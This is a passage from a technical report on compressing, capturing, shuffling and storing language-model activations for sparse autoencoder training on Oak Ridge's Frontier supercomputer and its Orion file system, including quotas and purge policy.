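The usual fix is to standardise each position of the vector first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over a sample of tokens. All positions then have a similar range. The program that reads the data reverses the calculation. The means and standard deviations take up almost no space because the whole cache shares one set.

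#### Two ways to test a compressed cache

Yeung tested thirteen storage formats on a cache of 20 million tokens from layer 6 of GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 values. The original cache used 32 bits per value. There were two tests:

- In the frozen-SAE test, an SAE trained on the original cache processes the compressed activations. The score is how closely each feature's activity matches its activity on the original data.
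- In the retraining test, a new SAE trains on the compressed cache with the same seed and the same order of tokens. The score is the share of the original SAE's features that have a close match in the new one, meaning a correlation above 0.9 over the same tokens.

The table gives the results for the main formats. In the new-seed row, nothing is compressed and only the seed changes.

| Format | Bytes per token | Frozen-SAE test (mean correlation) | Retraining test (features recovered) |
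|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (fp16) | 1,536 | 1.000 | 60.6% |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 0.999 | 53.8% |
| 4-bit, standardised | 388 | 0.985 | 38.0% |
| New seed, no compression | 3,072 | 1.000 | 23.0% |
| 4-bit, plain | 388 | 0.840 | 15.6% |
| 256 principal components | 512 | 0.810 | 7.8% |
| Random projection to 256 values | 512 | 0.580 | 2.8% |

The row for a new seed is the baseline for the last column, because SAE training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Lower precision may therefore not explain all of the 40% loss of features with 16-bit storage. When Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest step that 32 bits allow, retraining recovered only 70.5% of the features, a loss about three quarters as large as the one with 16-bit storage. A tiny change to the first batch caused a loss of about 35%, while the same change halfway through training caused almost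 none. Many of the missing features had only shifted slightly. With a looser threshold of 0.7, recovery after the one-in-a-million change rose to 89.8%.

The useful baseline is therefore the 23.0% of features that survive a new seed, which Yeung calls the reseeding floor. Researchers already accept that much variation whenever they train a single SAE and study its features. Standardised 4-bit storage changes fewer features than a new seed does, while plain 4-bit storage changes more, even though both use the same number of bytes.

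The features that a good 4-bit format loses are also mostly ones that a new seed would have lost. Among features that appeared with all three seeds, a rotated version of the standardised format recovered 88.8% and plain 4-bit storage recovered 58.9%. (The rotation mixes the positions of the vector before rounding. At 4 bits it made no detectable difference, so a group can leave it out.)

The methods in the last two rows of the table save space by storing fewer values per vector. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, and random projection keeps arbitrary ones. Both discard two thirds of the dimensions, and an SAE cannot recover features that depended on them. At 512 bytes per token, both take more space than standardised 4-bit storage, and an SAE recovers far fewer features from them.

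Neither of the checks that need less compute would have predicted these results. Reconstruction error hardly differed between 16-bit storage and the good 4-bit formats, although the share of recovered features fell from about 60% to 38%. The frozen-SAE test ranks the formats correctly but does not show how many features retraining will recover. It is the right test for a group that only wants to run already trained SAEs over a cache.

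#### How far the 4-bit result extends

The formats ranked in the same order on Pythia-1.4B, apart from near ties. Plain 4-bit storage did even worse there, recovering 2.8% of features at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16, against floors of 15.7% and 18.4%. Standardised and rotated 4-bit storage stayed above the floor at both layers, recovering about 26%. Two models are too few to show a trend with size, but larger models also have the outliers that cause the problem. Delisle and Tan found massive activations in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in their experiments.

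The advantage over a new seed shrinks as training gets longer. With ten times as much training on GPT-2, the floor rose to 42.3% and rotated 4-bit storage reached 46.3%. Published SAEs train for at least ten times longer still, and at that length the 4-bit format could fall below the floor, or both figures could keep rising together. For JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, even 16-bit storage was only slightly above the floor, so the test could not be used to tell the good formats apart.

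The 32-bit baseline makes 16-bit storage look more harmful than it usually is, because many groups run the language model in bf16, a 16-bit format, and storing bf16 output in bf16 loses nothing. Yeung found that running GPT-2 in bf16 changed slightly more features than 8-bit storage did at the shortest training length.

#### Lossless compression and CLT-Forge

A general-purpose compressor such as zstd can shrink the files further without changing any values. It reduced the 16-bit GPT-2 cache by 8%, the standardised 4-bit cache by 22%, and the plain 4-bit cache by 62%. The 62% reduction is a bad sign, because it reflects how little variety rounding had left in that cache.

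*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can help predict the MLP outputs of later layers as well as their own. The library rounds activations to 8 bits, using the largest value in each layer to set the scale, and then compresses them with zstd. Draye and colleagues report files four to seven times smaller than at 16 bits, with a 2–3% drop in reconstruction quality. For activations from 300 million tokens on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, storage fell from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

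The 20 TB figure is correct for one vector per layer. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a hidden size of 2,048, so at 16 bits

300 × 10^6 × 16 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 19.7 TB.

But a transcoder needs both the input and the output of each MLP, which would take 39 TB to store. The 4 TB figure probably also covers one vector per layer, because reducing 39 TB to 4 TB would require tenfold compression, more than the library's stated range for 8 bits.

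Going from 16 to 8 bits only halves the data, so zstd must have shrunk CLT-Forge's files by a further factor of 2 to 3.5. In the GPT-2 tests, zstd shrank a well-scaled 8-bit cache by a factor of 1.09. The larger savings in CLT-Forge suggest that a few outliers set the scale and most values fall on a small number of the 256 levels. This may have lost features even though reconstruction quality dropped only slightly, because reconstruction error revealed little about such losses in the GPT-2 tests. Standardising each position before quantising would be safer, but the files would compress less.

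### Combining the cuts

For the all-layer dataset, a cautious choice from the replay results is 320 million distinct tokens. This is the upper end of the range that Koriagin and colleagues give for 128,000 latents. An SAE would pass over them 25 times to reach 8 billion training examples. That is a longer run than any in the experiment, but the fitted formula gives a buffer of about 255 million for it, so 320 million leaves some margin. With 4 bits per value, the volume is

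320 × 10^6 × 7,168 × 61 × 0.5 bytes = 70 TB,

or one hundredth of 7.0 PB. Replay accounts for a factor of 25 and the number format for a factor of 4. The next table applies the same cuts to all three reference datasets, with a last column for the extrapolated buffer of 1.28 billion tokens for a million latents.

| Dataset | 8B tokens, 16 bits | 320M tokens, 16 bits | 320M tokens, 4 bits | 1.28B tokens, 4 bits |
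|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 115 TB | 4.6 TB | 1.1 TB | 4.6 TB |
| All-layer | 7.0 PB | 280 TB | 70 TB | 280 TB |
| Dense all-layer | 33 PB | 1.3 PB | 330 TB | 1.3 PB |

At 70 TB, the all-layer dataset would still exceed the 50 TB that a project on Orion gets by default. If zstd worked as well as it did on GPT-2, the total would be about 55 TB. Saving only every fourth layer would reduce the 70 TB to 18 TB.

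Neither replay nor 4-bit storage has been tested this way on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The largest models tested were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B for replay and Pythia-1.4B for 4-bit storage. The only test of the two together was on GPT-2, where standardised 4-bit storage with about five passes recovered 38.7% of features, compared with a floor of 33.3%. The 70 TB figure is therefore a reasonable target for planning, but the evidence for it is not strong enough to justify deleting a larger dataset.

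Replay saves more space than 4-bit storage and is better supported for reconstruction. A group that doubts the 4-bit result could keep 16 bits and, with replay, still need only 280 TB for all 61 layers. It could also test 4-bit storage on its own model first. The 16-bit buffer for one layer takes only 4.6 TB, and according to Yeung, establishing the floor and the other reference points takes four SAE training runs and two evaluation passes.

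## Writing and shuffling the activations

The GPUs that run the model produce activations continuously, and if they have to wait for a disk, the run slows to the disk's speed. The capture program therefore has to move the data off the GPUs without interrupting the model, and the file system has to write it as fast as the GPUs produce it. The tokens also have to be shuffled before an SAE trains on the data, which is hard when a dataset is hundreds of times larger than a computer's memory.

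### From the GPU to the disk

Goodfire has described in detail how it captured activations from Kimi K2 Thinking. Without optimization, processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, an open-source inference server that keeps GPUs busy by processing text from many requests together.

A language model processes many tokens of the text it is given in parallel, which is called prefill, and then writes new text one token at a time, which is called decode and is much slower per token. Goodfire used only prefill. A group that wants to study the model's own answers can still collect activations in prefill by generating the answers first and then feeding them back in as finished text.

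SGLang divides each layer of Kimi K2 among eight GPUs, so in the middle of a layer each GPU has only part of the result. The GPUs then combine their parts. Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the GPUs had merged the MLP's output, when the vector was complete and the program did not have to gather the pieces itself. From there the data took four steps to reach the disk:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging buffer in its own memory. This is fast, and the model can carry on with the next layer.
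2. The program puts a short record in a queue in CPU memory. The record gives the location of the copy, the tokens it belongs to and a signal for when the copy is complete.
3. A separate CPU thread waits for the signal, then moves the activations to pinned memory. The operating system cannot move or swap out this part of CPU memory, so the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
4. A writer thread restores the order of the tokens, compresses the activations and writes them to disk.

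The writer thread has to restore the tokens' order because SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into chunks that it processes at different times. The thread splits each batch back into texts, works out each token's position and labels the vectors accordingly.

Each eight-GPU node processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. At 14,336 bytes per token, each node produced 0.2 GB/s before compression, and a single flash drive can write data at that rate. Saving all 61 layers at the same speed would produce 12 GB/s per node, or 122 GB/s across all ten. One writer thread could not compress data that fast, so compression would also have to be spread over many threads.

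#### Ready-made capture software

Groups no longer have to modify an inference server themselves. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, present DMI-Lib, a general tool that also copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and exports them in the background. It slowed offline batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8%. The overhead stays low only while the link between GPU and CPU can keep up. When it can't, the user chooses whether the model waits or the tool skips some requests. In a test on a small Qwen model, reading the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical.

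vLLM, another open-source inference server, has included an export function since version 0.18. The first version stopped to write each file, according to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. vLLM's *Extract hidden states* now lists a pool of eight threads that write in the background.

Neither tool is easy to use with the largest models on Frontier. DMI-Lib uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so someone would have to port it to HIP, the similar system for Frontier's AMD GPUs. Schmitt-Ulms describes vLLM's export as working across several GPUs in a single node, but Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which is more than the 512 GB of GPU memory in a Frontier node.

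### When writing becomes the bottleneck on Frontier

How fast a model produces activations depends on how fast it processes tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. (This leaves out the extra cost of attention, which is small for short texts.) Each saved value takes 2 bytes, so the twos cancel:

bytes per second = operations per second × values saved per token ÷ parameters used per token

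AMD (2022) lists a peak of 383 trillion 16-bit matrix operations per second for the MI250X, the GPU in Frontier. Frontier has four of these GPUs in each of its 9,856 nodes, for a total peak of 15.1 × 10^18 operations per second. Real programs run well below peak. *Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (2023), a paper on the machine's architecture, reports 111 trillion operations per second on each half of an MI250X, or 58% of peak, for matrix multiplication alone. The table uses 30% of peak for a whole model, which would take careful tuning to reach.

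| Data saved | Per node | Whole machine | Nodes needed to reach Orion's peak write speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one layer | 0.02 GB/s | 0.18 TB/s | more than Frontier has |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all 126 layers | 2.3 GB/s | 23 TB/s | about 2,000 |
| Kimi K2, one layer | 0.1 GB/s | 1.0 TB/s | more than Frontier has |
| Kimi K2, all 61 layers | 6.3 GB/s | 62 TB/s | about 730 |

Orion's hard disks have a peak write speed of 4.6 TB/s, and *Frontier* reports a measured rate of 4.3 TB/s for large files. Running Llama on the whole machine and saving every layer would produce data five times faster than the disks could write it. Writing would become the bottleneck at about 25 saved layers.

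Kimi K2 produces data faster than Llama because it needs far less computation per token, which more than offsets its smaller vectors. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, so 30% of peak may be too high for Kimi K2. Even at 10%, running it on the whole machine and saving activations from every layer would produce 21 TB/s.

Few groups would get the whole machine for this. With 500 nodes, producing the 33 PB dense all-layer dataset would take about eight hours at 1.2 TB/s. Orion could handle that rate, but one project would be using a quarter of its peak write bandwidth throughout. For comparison, George, Hanley and colleagues (2024), in *Utilization Trends and I/O Patterns in the Orion-Lustre Filesystem*, found that the jobs they had logs for wrote 10 PB in the last three months of 2023.

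The one-layer dataset is easy to produce. A hundred nodes running Kimi K2 at 30% of peak would finish it in about three hours, writing at 10 GB/s.

#### Limits between the node and Orion

The connection between GPUs and CPU is unlikely to be a problem on Frontier. *Frontier* reports a measured total bandwidth of about 180 GB/s per node, nearly 30 times the highest rate in the table.

The network could be a bottleneck for jobs of about a hundred nodes. Frontier's compute nodes are in groups of 128, and the scheduler packs small jobs into one group where it can. There are five groups of storage servers, and *The Orion File System* (Mohr, Leverman and Hanley, 2023) gives 50 GB/s for the link between each compute group and each storage group. A compute group can therefore send 250 GB/s to Orion directly, or about 2 GB/s per node. That is slightly less than Llama produces with all its layers and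 a third of what Kimi K2 produces. The network can also route data through other groups, but those links carry other jobs' traffic.

The two flash drives inside each node could absorb a burst of writes. Together they wrote at 4.2 GB/s in the *Frontier* tests. (The 2 GB/s that OLCF lists is probably for one drive.) Together they hold about 3.5 TB, so Llama's activations would fill them in 25 minutes, and the job would still have to copy everything to Orion before it ended.

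### How Orion stores a file

Lieberum and colleagues stored Gemma Scope's activations as raw bytes in files of 10 to 20 GiB, called shards. Under Orion's default layout, a 16 GiB shard would be divided among three kinds of storage:

- The first 256 KB go to the flash drives that hold the metadata.
- The part from 256 KB to 8 MB goes to one flash storage target.
- The rest, 99.95% of the shard, goes to one hard-disk target. Lustre assigns this space in steps of 16 GB, so it can switch to another target if the first is nearly full.

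Only a file larger than 128 GB spreads over more hard-disk targets, eight at a time. The layout suits the mix of file sizes Oak Ridge expected. *Deploying a Parallel File System for the World's First Exascale Supercomputer* (Hanley, Leverman and colleagues) estimates from an earlier file system that 70% of files would fit within 256 KB and another 18% within 8 MB. The remaining 12% would take up more than 98% of the space.

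Orion has 900 hard-disk targets, each a set of 53 drives. Dividing the peak write speed among them gives about 5 GB/s per target. A single shard can't be written faster than that, but the one-layer dataset has about 6,700 shards, or seven per target. If many nodes write different shards at once, they use many targets without any manual striping. For this reason, OLCF lists programs that write one file per process among those that gain little from striping.

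Separate shards also avoid conflicts over locks. Lustre locks part of a file while a node writes to it, so nodes that append to the same file have to wait for each other. Creating many files in one directory at the same time causes similar delays, which a group can avoid by giving each node its own directory.

#### Why small files cause trouble

An alternative is to write one file per text. vLLM's exporter writes one file per request. For texts of 1,024 tokens and one layer of Kimi K2, each file would be 14.7 MB and the dataset would have 7.8 million files. Storing all layers, with a separate file for each layer of each text, would take 477 million files. For comparison, George and colleagues counted 2.97 billion files on all of Orion in March 2024.

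Creating that many files is slow but possible. In tests by Mohr and colleagues, half of Frontier's nodes created about 25,700 files per second in a shared directory, so 477 million would take about five hours. A bigger problem is that too much of the data would go to flash, where Orion keeps the first 8 MB of each file. That is more than half of a 14.7 MB file. The all-layer dataset would put 3.9 PB on the flash targets, over a third of their capacity, and 125 TB on the project's metadata target, about half the space there. Storing 4-bit values would make the imbalance worse, because the files would shrink to 3.7 MB and none of the data would reach the hard disks.

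With 16 GiB shards, the same dataset has about 407,000 files and takes up only 3.3 TB of the flash targets.

#### What has gone wrong on Orion

Oak Ridge staff have had to deal with both small files and files on the wrong kind of storage. In *Orion User Update 2025*, Frenza (2025) blamed a poor start to the year on overfull flash targets and unsuitable file layouts, along with hardware failures, slow switching to backup servers and a bug in Lustre. Staff addressed the full flash targets and unsuitable layouts by restriping files, which means moving them to better layouts.

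The flash problem persisted a year later, when Frenza, Mohr and colleagues (2026) called it an "on-going battle" in *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems*. When a flash target is more than 85% full, an alert goes out and staff look for the project responsible, generally by checking average file sizes. Empty files, small directories and links to deleted files were also using up metadata space, and one project can fill its metadata target this way while other targets have room.

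Files get bad layouts when users set striping by hand or when software libraries choose a layout without accounting for Orion's different kinds of storage. OLCF warns that a manual striping command puts the file on flash unless the user specifies the hard disks. A group that made this mistake with the all-layer dataset would try to put 7.0 PB on flash targets with a total capacity of 10.1 PB.

### Shuffling a dataset that does not fit in memory

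Storing activations in the order they arrive and reading them from random positions during training is simple but far too slow. *How to shuffle a big dataset*, a post from the trading firm Jane Street, describes a test with 220 million examples of 9 KB each, not much smaller than a 14 KB activation. Reading them in random order from compressed files would have taken 2.75 years, while shuffling the files first and then reading them in sequence would take about a day. Compression accounts for part of the difference, but even with uncompressed data on local flash drives, sequential reading was 48 times faster than random reading.

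Jane Street's method takes two passes. The first pass reads the data in order and adds each example to one of M files, chosen at random. The second loads one file at a time into memory, shuffles it and writes it out. The result is a perfect shuffle, because the two passes are equivalent to giving every example a random number between 0 and 1 and sorting by it. With 1,000 files, choosing the file is the same as sorting by the first three digits after the decimal point, and shuffling within the file is the same as sorting by the remaining digits.

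#### Anthropic's method

Anthropic first used a method that was quicker to program, in which K jobs each read the entire dataset and kept only their own share of the shuffled output. By the time the dataset reached 100 TB, shuffling took days. If each job keeps its share in 100 GB of memory, the one-layer dataset needs about 1,150 jobs that each read 115 TB. Together they would read 132 PB, which would take more than six hours even with all of Orion's peak read bandwidth.

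In the method that replaced it, each job reads only its own part of the dataset, shuffles it and splits it into K files. The first files from all the jobs make up the first 1/K of the output, the second files make up the next 1/K, and so on. Each of these K sections still has to be shuffled, so the jobs repeat the process until every section fits in memory. With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 files per pass, two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle 1 PB.

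The one-layer dataset therefore needs three passes. The first divides 115 TB into 100 groups of 1.15 TB, the second divides these into 10,000 groups of 11.5 GB, and the third shuffles each group in memory. Each pass reads and writes the whole dataset, so the three passes read 344 TB and write 344 TB in total. At a combined 100 GB/s, this would take about two hours. The input of a pass has to stay on disk until the output is complete, so the project needs 230 TB of space for a 115 TB dataset.

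Anthropic's files are all the same size, so the result isn't quite a perfect shuffle. Each job contributes the same amount to every part of the output, whereas in a perfect shuffle the amounts would vary by chance. This should not matter for SAE training, and spreading the data more evenly might help slightly.

The all-layer dataset does not need a fourth pass, because a group can shuffle each layer separately. Using the same random seed for every layer keeps the tokens in the same order across layers, as crosscoders require. The total traffic would be 42 PB.

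#### Avoiding the extra passes

Jane Street also points out that both passes can be combined with work that has to happen anyway. The capture program can do the first pass by writing each activation directly to a random file. The training program can do the second by shuffling each file when loading it.

Each Frontier node has 512 GB of CPU memory, so 1,200 groups of 96 GB would be enough for the one-layer dataset. If 100 nodes capture the activations and each writes its own file for every group, there are 120,000 files of about 1 GB each, which is a reasonable size for Orion. The shuffle adds no disk traffic.

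#### Shuffling in buckets

Lieberum and colleagues' buckets of about a million activations are even simpler to shuffle. A bucket from Gemma 2 9B takes up 14 GB, about the size of one shard, so a program can shuffle it in memory before writing it.

If texts are about 1,000 tokens long, a bucket contains tokens from about 1,000 texts, and a batch of 4,096 activations has around four tokens from each. However, about 240 batches in a row draw on the same 1,000 texts. This would be harmful if the texts were sorted by source or topic, since the SAE might train only on program code for hundreds of steps. A group can prevent that by shuffling the texts before running the model. Eight billion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 32 GB and fit in the memory of one node. With the texts in random order, Lieberum and colleagues' guess that a perfect shuffle would add little seems reasonable, although a direct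 comparison would require few resources and nobody seems to have published one.

#### Shuffling across many nodes

A supercomputer can instead load the whole dataset into the memory of many nodes and exchange activations over the network. The one-layer dataset would take up 382 GB on each of 300 Frontier nodes. *Frontier* reports 30 to 32 GB/s per node when all nodes send data to each other, so the exchange would take about 13 seconds. That rate is for 128 KB messages, so the program would have to pack about nine activations into each message. Reading and writing the dataset would take most of the time, just over three minutes each at an assumed 2 GB/s per node.

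The table compares the methods for the one-layer dataset. It leaves out the first write and the reading during training, which every method needs.

| Method | Extra reading | Extra writing | Extra disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job reads everything | 132 PB | 115 TB | 115 TB |
| Anthropic's method, three passes | 344 TB | 344 TB | 115 TB |
| In memory on 300 nodes | 115 TB | 115 TB | 115 TB |
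| Two passes, combined with capture and training | none | none | none |
| Buckets of a million | none | none | none |

For a new dataset, it is easiest to shuffle the texts first and then the activations in buckets. The combined two-pass method uses no more disk traffic and mixes the tokens completely, but it needs a more complicated capture program. The other methods are mainly useful for a dataset that already exists in the wrong order. If replay reduces the one-layer dataset to 320 million tokens, it takes up only 4.6 TB, and a dozen nodes can shuffle it in memory.

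Complete shuffling separates each activation from its neighbours, which researchers need to see how a feature behaves across a passage. Anthropic used a dataset of 100 million tokens for this purpose. An unshuffled copy of that size would add 1.4 TB per layer for a model like Kimi K2.

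## Orion's capacity, quotas and purge rules

After shuffling, the activations have to stay on Orion until the last SAE has trained on them. Orion is large enough to hold even the dense all-layer dataset, but a project's default quota is 50 TB per work area, and OLCF deletes files that nobody has used for 90 days. A group that needs petabytes for months therefore has to ask for a larger quota and more time before its files are deleted.

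### The three tiers

Orion has one tier of hard disks and two of flash, one of them for metadata. Oak Ridge staff have given three sets of figures for the sizes:

| Tier | Drives | OLCF, current documentation | Mohr and colleagues, 2023 | Frenza and colleagues, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk | 47,700 | 679 PB | 667.6 PB | 593 PB |
| Flash | 5,400 | 11.5 PB | 11.4 PB | 10.1 PB |
| Metadata flash | 480 | 10 PB | 9.7 PB | – |

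The 2026 figures are almost certainly lower because they are in binary units, not because Orion has shrunk. Converted to decimal units, 593 PiB is 667.7 PB and 10.1 PiB is 11.4 PB, which match the 2023 figures. The conversion explains most of the gap between 593 and 679, and the remaining 11.4 PB is the size of the flash tier. Hanley and colleagues gave 679 PB as the usable space of the whole file system, and the 2023 figures for hard disk and flash add up to exactly that. OLCF's documentation probably lists this combined total as the capacity of the hard disks alone.

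These capacities already allow for redundancy. The hard disks have a raw capacity of 858.6 PB, but Orion stores two blocks of parity (data for rebuilding lost blocks) with every eleven blocks of data, and it reserves the equivalent of two drives in every set of 53 as spares. That leaves 699 PB, and file system overhead presumably explains why the usable capacity is lower still. Parity lets Orion rebuild data after a drive fails, but it can't restore deleted files.

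When George and colleagues profiled Orion in March 2024, its files took up 193.65 PiB (218 PB), about a third of the hard-disk space. A newer figure does not seem to be public, and usage may have grown in the more than two years since. In OLCF's 2024 user survey, 96% of Orion's users were satisfied with its size, the highest score for any aspect of the system.

### The 50 TB quota

A project can have three kinds of work area on Orion. Member Work is a private directory for each member, Project Work is shared by the whole project, and World Work is also open to users outside it. Projects subject to export controls do not get a World Work area. Each area has a default quota of 50 TB. A project with five members would nominally have 350 TB, but 250 TB of that would be in private directories that other members cannot read by default. A shared cache belongs in Project Work, so its default limit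 is 50 TB.

At 16 bits per value, 50 TB holds one layer's activations for about 3.5 billion tokens from a model with d = 7,168, or 1.5 billion tokens from Llama 3.1 405B. Goodfire's Kimi K2 Thinking dataset would therefore fit even without compression, but a second copy would not, so the group would have to shuffle the data without making one.

The table compares the sizes of the three reference datasets with Orion's capacity and the quota. The last two columns include the reductions from replay and 4-bit storage.

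| Dataset | Size | Share of 679 PB | Multiple of 50 TB | Multiple with 320M tokens, 16 bits | Multiple with 320M tokens, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer | 115 TB | 0.02% | 2.3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| All-layer | 7.0 PB | 1.0% | 140 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Dense all-layer | 33 PB | 4.9% | 660 | 26 | 6.6 |

With replay alone, one layer of any of these models fits easily.

#### How firm the limit is

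The 50 TB figure is a default, and OLCF can change a project's space on request. OLCF states in its documentation that "there are no hard quota limits for project storage", but that a project request should report an upper storage limit.

OLCF's policy guide distinguishes hard quotas, which the system can enforce, from soft quotas, which staff enforce. When a project exceeds a soft quota, staff contact the principal investigator and ask for data to be deleted if at all possible. Orion's quota appears to be soft. *OLCF Storage and Orion Best Practices* (Parete-Koon and Hanley, 2023) includes sample output from Lustre's quota command with a limit of zero, which means that no limit is set. Its table of Orion's storage rules lists no quota, although its table for the archive does. Staff may have changed the settings since 2023, so a group should check its own limit before a large run.

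If the 50 TB limit is still soft, a job that exceeds it will not fail, and the group may not notice. A hundred nodes capturing one layer of Kimi K2 at a combined 10 GB/s would reach 50 TB in 83 minutes. The quota command reports a total for each user or Unix group, but Renaud (2025), in *OLCF Best Practices & New User Overview*, told users that OLCF had no good tools for monitoring usage on Lustre and that they should ask the help desk. Frenza listed a user dashboard for Orion among the improvements planned that year.

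The storage limit in the project request should include working space. Shuffling the whole all-layer dataset at once with Anthropic's method would take 14 PB. Shuffling one layer at a time needs only enough extra space for one layer, so a limit of about 7.1 PB would be enough.

### The 90-day purge

Lustre records when a file was last read, when its contents last changed, and when its metadata last changed. Frenza and colleagues explain that a file counts as unused only if all three timestamps are more than 90 days old. The purge runs continuously. In OLCF's example, a file last used on 2 October 2024 becomes eligible for deletion on 1 January 2025, and a file last used on 3 October becomes eligible a day later.

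OLCF does not back up Orion and cannot restore deleted files, so a project has to copy anything it wants to keep to the Kronos nearline archive or to another site. Before Frontier entered full operation, insideHPC's *Orion* reported that files older than 90 days would move to an archive, but the current rules do not provide for this.

Parete-Koon and Hanley write that users often ask for a list of files that are about to expire, but that providing one is usually infeasible. A group with a few thousand large shards can easily make its own list from the timestamps, which is another advantage of large shards over millions of small files.

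The purge applies to each file separately, so a group can lose part of a cache while still using the rest. Suppose a group stores 8 billion tokens but trains only narrow SAEs, which need 4 billion. If the training program always reads the same half of the shards, the other half will expire. The purge leaves empty directories, so the directory tree would look intact. A program that trains on whatever files it finds would then use a smaller dataset without giving an error. Checking the files against a list of expected shards before each run would catch this.

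#### How PoliMOR deletes files

Oak Ridge wrote its own purge software, which George, Brumgard and colleagues describe in *PoliMOR* (2023). They rejected Robinhood, the leading open-source alternative, partly because it could not run across several servers. Robinhood also keeps a database of every file and works best when the whole database fits in memory. That is practical for millions of files, but Oak Ridge designed Orion for up to 10 billion.

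PoliMOR has no permanent database. Three kinds of small program, called agents, pass messages to each other:

1. Scan agents go through the directories and send out each file's timestamps, size and other metadata.
2. Policy agents compare the metadata with the rules and put files that are due for deletion in a queue.
3. Purge agents take files from the queue and delete them.

The queues are short and stay in memory, so that agents do not act on outdated information. Staff can add more agents of any kind. On Orion, the agents run on six servers.

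On a test system with 10 million files, three scan agents and three purge agents finished within an hour and a half. At that speed, they would need about 19 days to go through the 3 billion files on Orion in March 2024. The production system may well be faster, since staff can run more agents, but a file could still remain for some days past its 90-day limit because no agent has reached it.

#### Why some old files survive

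Some files last longer because of a safety check. To reduce the load on the file system, the scan agents read metadata with a quick method that can return outdated values. Before deleting a file, a purge agent reads the metadata again in full, and it keeps the file if the timestamps differ.

Frenza and colleagues report that such mismatches are not as rare as staff expected. Restriping is one of the biggest causes because it changes the metadata timestamp. Some old files that nobody had restriped also had mismatched timestamps. Later passes remove some of these files, and staff run a second copy of PoliMOR that sweeps the same project several times to catch more.

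A group should not rely on this delay, because Frenza and colleagues plan to switch PoliMOR to the standard way of reading metadata, which should reduce the number of mismatches. Staff also start purges by hand. When they trace an overfull flash target to a project more than 90 days old, they check whether the project has an exemption. If not, they run a separate purge until most of its old files are gone. A cache made of millions of small files could therefore draw staff's attention to a project's old data.

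### Fitting experiments into 90 days

If a group captures all 61 layers at once and then trains on them one after another, it must finish a layer every day and a half, or the files for the last layers will be purged before any SAE has trained on them. For the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, it must finish one every 17 hours. These times include waiting in the job queue. If training takes several passes over the data, only the first pass over each layer has to fall within 90 days of capture, because each pass restarts the 90-day period for the files it reads.

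The group could relax the schedule in two ways:

- It could train on three layers at a time, using separate nodes for each. Each layer would then have more than four days.
- It could capture the layers in three batches of 20 or 21 and delete each batch after training. This would also allow about four days per layer, and the most space needed at any time would fall from 7.0 PB to 2.4 PB. The drawback is that the language model has to process the text three times.

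Crosscoders that train on all layers together avoid the problem because every run reads the whole dataset. Replay also helps, since an SAE that makes 25 passes over 320 million tokens reads every file repeatedly.

A cache is most at risk of being purged between experiments. After training SAEs, researchers usually study the features on a much smaller sample. Running an SAE over 100 million of the 8 billion tokens reads only 84 of the one-layer dataset's 6,700 shards, or about 1%, and the unread shards get closer to being purged. If the group wants to train an improved SAE four months after the first, it will probably have to capture most of the activations again.

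#### When space runs short or the project ends

According to the policy guide, OLCF staff may also ask a project to reduce its data when the file system is nearly full, even if the 90 days have not passed. A project holding 7 PB would be an obvious candidate.

When a project ends, it loses access to Frontier's compute nodes and has 30 days in which members can log in only to retrieve data. Copying the all-layer dataset elsewhere in that time would require a steady 2.7 GB/s, or 12.7 GB/s for the dense all-layer dataset. The usual purge still applies to files on Orion, and OLCF deletes whatever remains 90 days after the project ends.

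### Exemptions from the quota and the purge

OLCF's Resource Utilization Council decides on exemptions and reviews requests every week. Users apply through the help desk. Renaud describes the exemptions as temporary and advises users to apply well in advance and explain why the existing limits are a problem. Parete-Koon and Hanley add that purge exemptions are short and are for well-justified, well-defined needs. They ask that requests include the amount of data, the length of the exemption, and a plan for reducing the data and moving it off Lustre.

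An activation project could ask for 7.0 PB at the start and offer to delete each layer's activations as soon as its SAE is finished. If training takes three days per layer, all 61 layers would take about six months. The deletions would free 115 TB every three days, so average use over that period would be about half the initial amount. An SAE with 131,072 latents for d = 7,168 has about 1.9 billion parameters, or 7.5 GB at 32 bits each, so keeping all 61 SAEs afterwards would take less than half a terabyte.

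OLCF does not state a maximum, so it is hard to predict whether the council would regard six months as short. The three-batch schedule would be easier to justify because it needs a third of the space. It also doesn't require any file to be kept for more than 90 days without use, so the group would need only a higher quota.

#### Resetting the clock without using the data

A group could also try to avoid the purge by reading a few bytes from each file every couple of months. OLCF's policy guide has no rule against this, and a recently read file does not meet the purge criteria. But the guide says that files should not stay in the work areas for long and should move to longer-term storage as soon as nobody is actively using them. Keeping petabytes of idle data on Orion this way would go against the purpose of that rule, and staff could still ask the project to delete it. An exemption is safer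 because staff check for one before they purge a project by hand.

### Precedents for petabyte datasets

insideHPC quoted Dustin Leverman, who oversaw Orion's installation, as saying that one Frontier user had a single job that would generate 80 PB. That is more than twice the size of the dense all-layer dataset. The figure was a forecast, and Leverman did not say how much of the data would be on Orion at once.

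*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, a simulation of the evolution of the universe with four trillion particles. It ran for 196 hours on 9,000 Frontier nodes and wrote more than 100 PB to Orion, though not all of that data was necessarily kept. Leverman may have had this project in mind, although he did not name the user.

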